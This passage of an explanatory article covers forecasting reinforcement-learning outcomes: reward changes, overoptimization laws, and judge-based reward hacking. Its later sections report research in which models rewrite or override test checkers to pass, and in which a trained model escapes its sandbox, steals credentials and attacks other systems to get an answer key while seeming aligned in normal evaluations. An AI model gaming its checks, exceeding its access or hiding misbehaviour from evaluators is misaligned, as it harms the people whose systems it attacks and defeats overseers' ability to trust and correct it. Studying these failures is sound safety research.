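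The covariance rule shows how a change in the reward affects a particular behavior. Suppose answers in which a model checks its work earn an average reward of 0.7, while other answers earn 0.5 and are 400 tokens shorter. If the developer subtracts a penalty for every token, checking initially becomes more common only when the penalty is below 0.2/400, or 0.0005 per token.

Rescoring works best when the outputs come from the model that the new run will start from. Outputs from the old run came from a model that was changing as it trained, so they need importance weights as well as new scores. Rescoring fails if the new reward would have changed what the model saw. For example, an agent that reads test results and revises its program would have written something else if the tests had been different.

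A direction in weight space can't be corrected this way. It is the sum of many updates, each of which depended on advantages under the old reward, and the contribution of each attempt can't be recovered from the sum. Extending the direction therefore predicts the result of more training on the old reward. The ceiling of a fitted score curve also applies only to the old reward. With either method, the developer needs a new observation window after the reward changes.

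### A length penalty that worked from only one checkpoint

The same change in reward can succeed or fail depending on what the model has already learned. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) showed this with small transformers trained from scratch to multiply 15 numbers, each 1 or −1. In the pretraining data, 10% of the solutions wrote out every intermediate product, 10% skipped about half of them, and 80% gave only the answer. Calculating the product in one step is very hard to learn, so a model that answers immediately is guessing. The model learned to write full solutions early in pretraining and medium-length ones later.

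The researchers started RL from checkpoints at 5,000 and 50,000 pretraining steps. When they rewarded only correct answers, both models learned the task. The model from the 5,000-step checkpoint wrote almost only full solutions, while the other wrote both full and medium ones. The researchers then subtracted 0.4 × length/15 from the reward. With this penalty, RL produced an accurate model with shorter answers when it started from the 50,000-step checkpoint, but failed when it started from the 5,000-step one.

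A forecaster who knew only that both checkpoints had succeeded under the old reward would have had no reason to expect this. Calculating the new average reward for each kind of answer is more informative. The table assumes that the model always correctly carries out any kind of solution it has learned.

| Kind of answer | Length | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 15 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
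| Medium solution, learned | 8 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Medium solution, not yet learned | 8 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Immediate guess | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the failure to the early checkpoint's inability to write correct medium solutions. That may not be the whole explanation, because full solutions still earn more than guesses if they are correct more than about 87% of the time. But the penalty shrinks their maximum advantage from 0.50 to 0.13. The early checkpoint's accuracy may have been below 87%, or RL may have been too slow to benefit from such a small advantage. A forecaster could have investigated the first possibility by sampling answers from the checkpoint before RL. The experiment covers one toy task and one penalty strength, so it can't show how common such failures are.

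### The laws of overoptimization

A fixed reward can also track the goal less well as training continues. Most rewards are proxies for what developers want, and strong optimization may raise the proxy at the expense of the real goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this overoptimization and gives formulas for it.

Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in the gold score is

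best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

RL: R = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes the initial benefit of optimization, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. In an invented example for best-of-n, a is 1 and b is 0.1. The table compares the law with a straight line through the law's values at d = 1 and d = 2.

| d | Law | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
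| 5 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.2 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) = 5. By d = 8 it has fallen to its value at d = 2, while the straight line predicts 5.8.

Knowing the formula helps only if the early measurements are precise. If the forecaster had measured 1.65 instead of 1.60 at d = 2, the fitted peak would be at d = 6.5 and the predicted gain at d = 8 would be 3.0, almost twice the real value. The RL peak, at d = exp(a/b − 1), is even more sensitive. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.20 to 0.18 moves it from about 55 to 95, but moves the best-of-n peak by only 11%.

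Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions in an experiment up to n = 60,000. The extrapolation is short in terms of d, which rises only from about 2.4 to 3.2. They also extended fits of the RL law to larger divergences, but chose that formula after trying several on their data.

Predicting when an RL run will peak also requires knowing how fast d grows. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. RL also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. So although best-of-n samples take little compute, constants fitted to them can't be used directly in the RL law.

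The RL law also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the true score and found that the law's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the law, so the data couldn't establish which of the two was right.

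### How the peak depends on preference data

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave higher gold scores, but they found no simple formula for the improvement. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model in which the true scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N random answers scores about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and choosing it produces a KL divergence of about log N. A KL divergence of K can therefore raise the score by at most σ√(2K).

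The data imposes another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those it has information about. If a share p of the possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, the two limits combine into

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Beyond a KL divergence of about log(2pM), further optimization can't raise this limit. Nobody knows p for real prompts, but with M = 300,000 comparisons, this threshold is 13.3 if p is 1 and 8.7 if p is 0.01. The bound explains why gains stop, but not how far the true score falls afterward.

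Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gain depends on the amount of data by training proxies on M comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, which had 600 million parameters, a formula based on √(log M) fitted the peak gain with an R² of 0.992. Formulas based on log M, √M and M had R² values of 0.990, 0.803 and 0.571. With noisy labels, log M fitted this proxy slightly better than √(log M), but √(log M) fitted the larger proxies better.

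The two best formulas give similar forecasts. For another tenfold increase in data, to 3 million comparisons, √(log M) predicts a further gain about 30% as large as the one seen between 600 and 300,000, and log M predicts 37%. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so the variety of prompts may have contributed as much to the improvement as the number of comparisons. They also calculated all the results by selecting or reweighting fixed outputs, so the formulas still need to be tested on RL runs that change the model.

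### The rise and fall in recent RL runs

Two 2026 studies of rubric-based RL found that the true score can still peak and decline in actual training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. With the weak judge, the score on HealthBench, an outside medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint.

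Testing the judges beforehand would have given some warning. Measured against a panel of three stronger models, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria, while the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly accepted 4.8%. But the weak judge's initial error rate understated the problem, because training favors answers that exploit its errors. Early in the run, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, and by the end it rejected 65%. For the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

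Yang and colleagues saw a larger decline when they trained Qwen3-8B on science questions. According to a stronger judge, the model's score on an outside test peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 240, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. Extrapolating the stronger judge's scores from the first 200 steps, without allowing for a peak, would have predicted further improvement. Both studies report results by training step, so they support the general shape of Gao and colleagues' curves but do not test the formulas.

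Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving a random selection of criteria out of the reward at each step. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this on average changes only the scale of each answer's advantage, so a forecaster who used only the average reward would have expected little difference. But the science test score fell by 16.4 points when about half the criteria were left out, compared with 21.5 points when all were kept. This is probably because satisfying the same criterion was no longer rewarded at every step.

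A developer can't find the peak from the training reward, which was highest at or near the last checkpoint in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs. They propose a measure that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the measure compares the probabilities the model gives those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities were closest within 100 steps of the true peak in every run. A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop, but it identifies a peak only after the run has passed it.

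Even a strong judge can score answers only on what the rubric contains. Graders who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong judge, but graders who judged overall quality without it preferred the original model. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. Using even a perfect forecast of the rubric score to predict overall quality would have given the wrong direction of change.

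### When the model discovers an exploit

Overoptimization can build up gradually, but a successful exploit can reverse a trend within a few steps. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes such a reversal in two models that could rewrite the tests for their coding problems. For about ten steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests but earned no reward. They then tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25, when they went back to rewriting the tests and succeeded. The same pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model. A line fitted to the rate of cheating over the first 25 steps would have predicted that cheating would keep declining.

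Cheating can also spread when there is almost none at first. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks it in another. A model could solve the puzzle or alter either file so that the check passed. The researchers could also verify the arithmetic themselves, so they knew both the training reward and the true one.

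When the researchers applied RL directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the check, so about 1.2% were cheats. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated before RL. During RL, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B came to cheat in 80% to 90% of attempts, and as cheating emerged, the true reward leveled off or fell.

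A forecaster who estimated the cheating rate from a modest number of samples would have missed this. Inspecting the fine-tuning data would have revealed the exploit, but not which models would use it. Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on the same examples but hardly ever cheated. The data also seems to have influenced how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B overrode the checking function in nearly all its cheats, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through RL alone, changed the puzzle's target number.

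Forecasting the discovery of an exploit is more realistic if the same exploit has already appeared in other runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict the onset of hacking, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. They collected 325 RL runs on coding problems with known loopholes. A higher hacking rate before training did not necessarily mean an earlier onset, and repeated runs of the same recipe varied considerably. They therefore predict a range of possible onsets.

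Their simulator assigns each training problem probabilities of a correct solution, a hack, and anything else. At each simulated step, it samples attempts and then adjusts the probabilities. It learns these adjustments from real runs, including how a hack on one problem makes hacks on others more likely. Repeating the simulation gives a distribution of when hacking begins under a recipe that nobody has run.

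Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 600-million-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the recipes had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the real order. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. The real runs did worse because onsets vary so much by chance. Even the average of all ten runs would have missed each group of five by roughly 12%, so the simulator did about as well as this test can measure.

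This is the best result so far for forecasting when hacking will take over. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to find an order of training problems that let the model train 96.6% longer before hacking took over. But the target runs used the same pool of problems as the reference runs, and a detector for the hacks already existed. The simulator can predict when a known exploit will take over, but not whether a model will find an exploit that no reference run contains.

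### Effects outside the training tasks

Learning an exploit may also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack production coding environments later showed misaligned behavior in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026).

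When the prompt described the loopholes but told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most settings. The effects on their other behavior were much less consistent. One run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave misaligned responses in 65% of cases on the Frame Colleague test, while GPT-OSS-120B showed little increase in misalignment in the prompted experiment. Two models became more misaligned after reading invented documents about the hacks, before RL began. A developer who correctly forecasts that a model will learn to hack therefore can't infer from that how it will behave on other tasks.

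The effects can be severe in a more capable model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to obtain an answer key. The starting checkpoint never made an unauthorized attack in these tests.

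A forecast made before the model learned to hack could have been right about the training reward and still missed all of this, because a successful hack raises the reward just as an honest solution does. Reweighting the starting checkpoint's test outputs would have predicted no attacks, because those outputs contained none. Even with an accurate forecast of the final weights, researchers would have needed the right tests to detect the problem. The trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no misaligned way to score higher, and Anthropic's researchers found the problem very hard to detect with normal behavioral evaluations.
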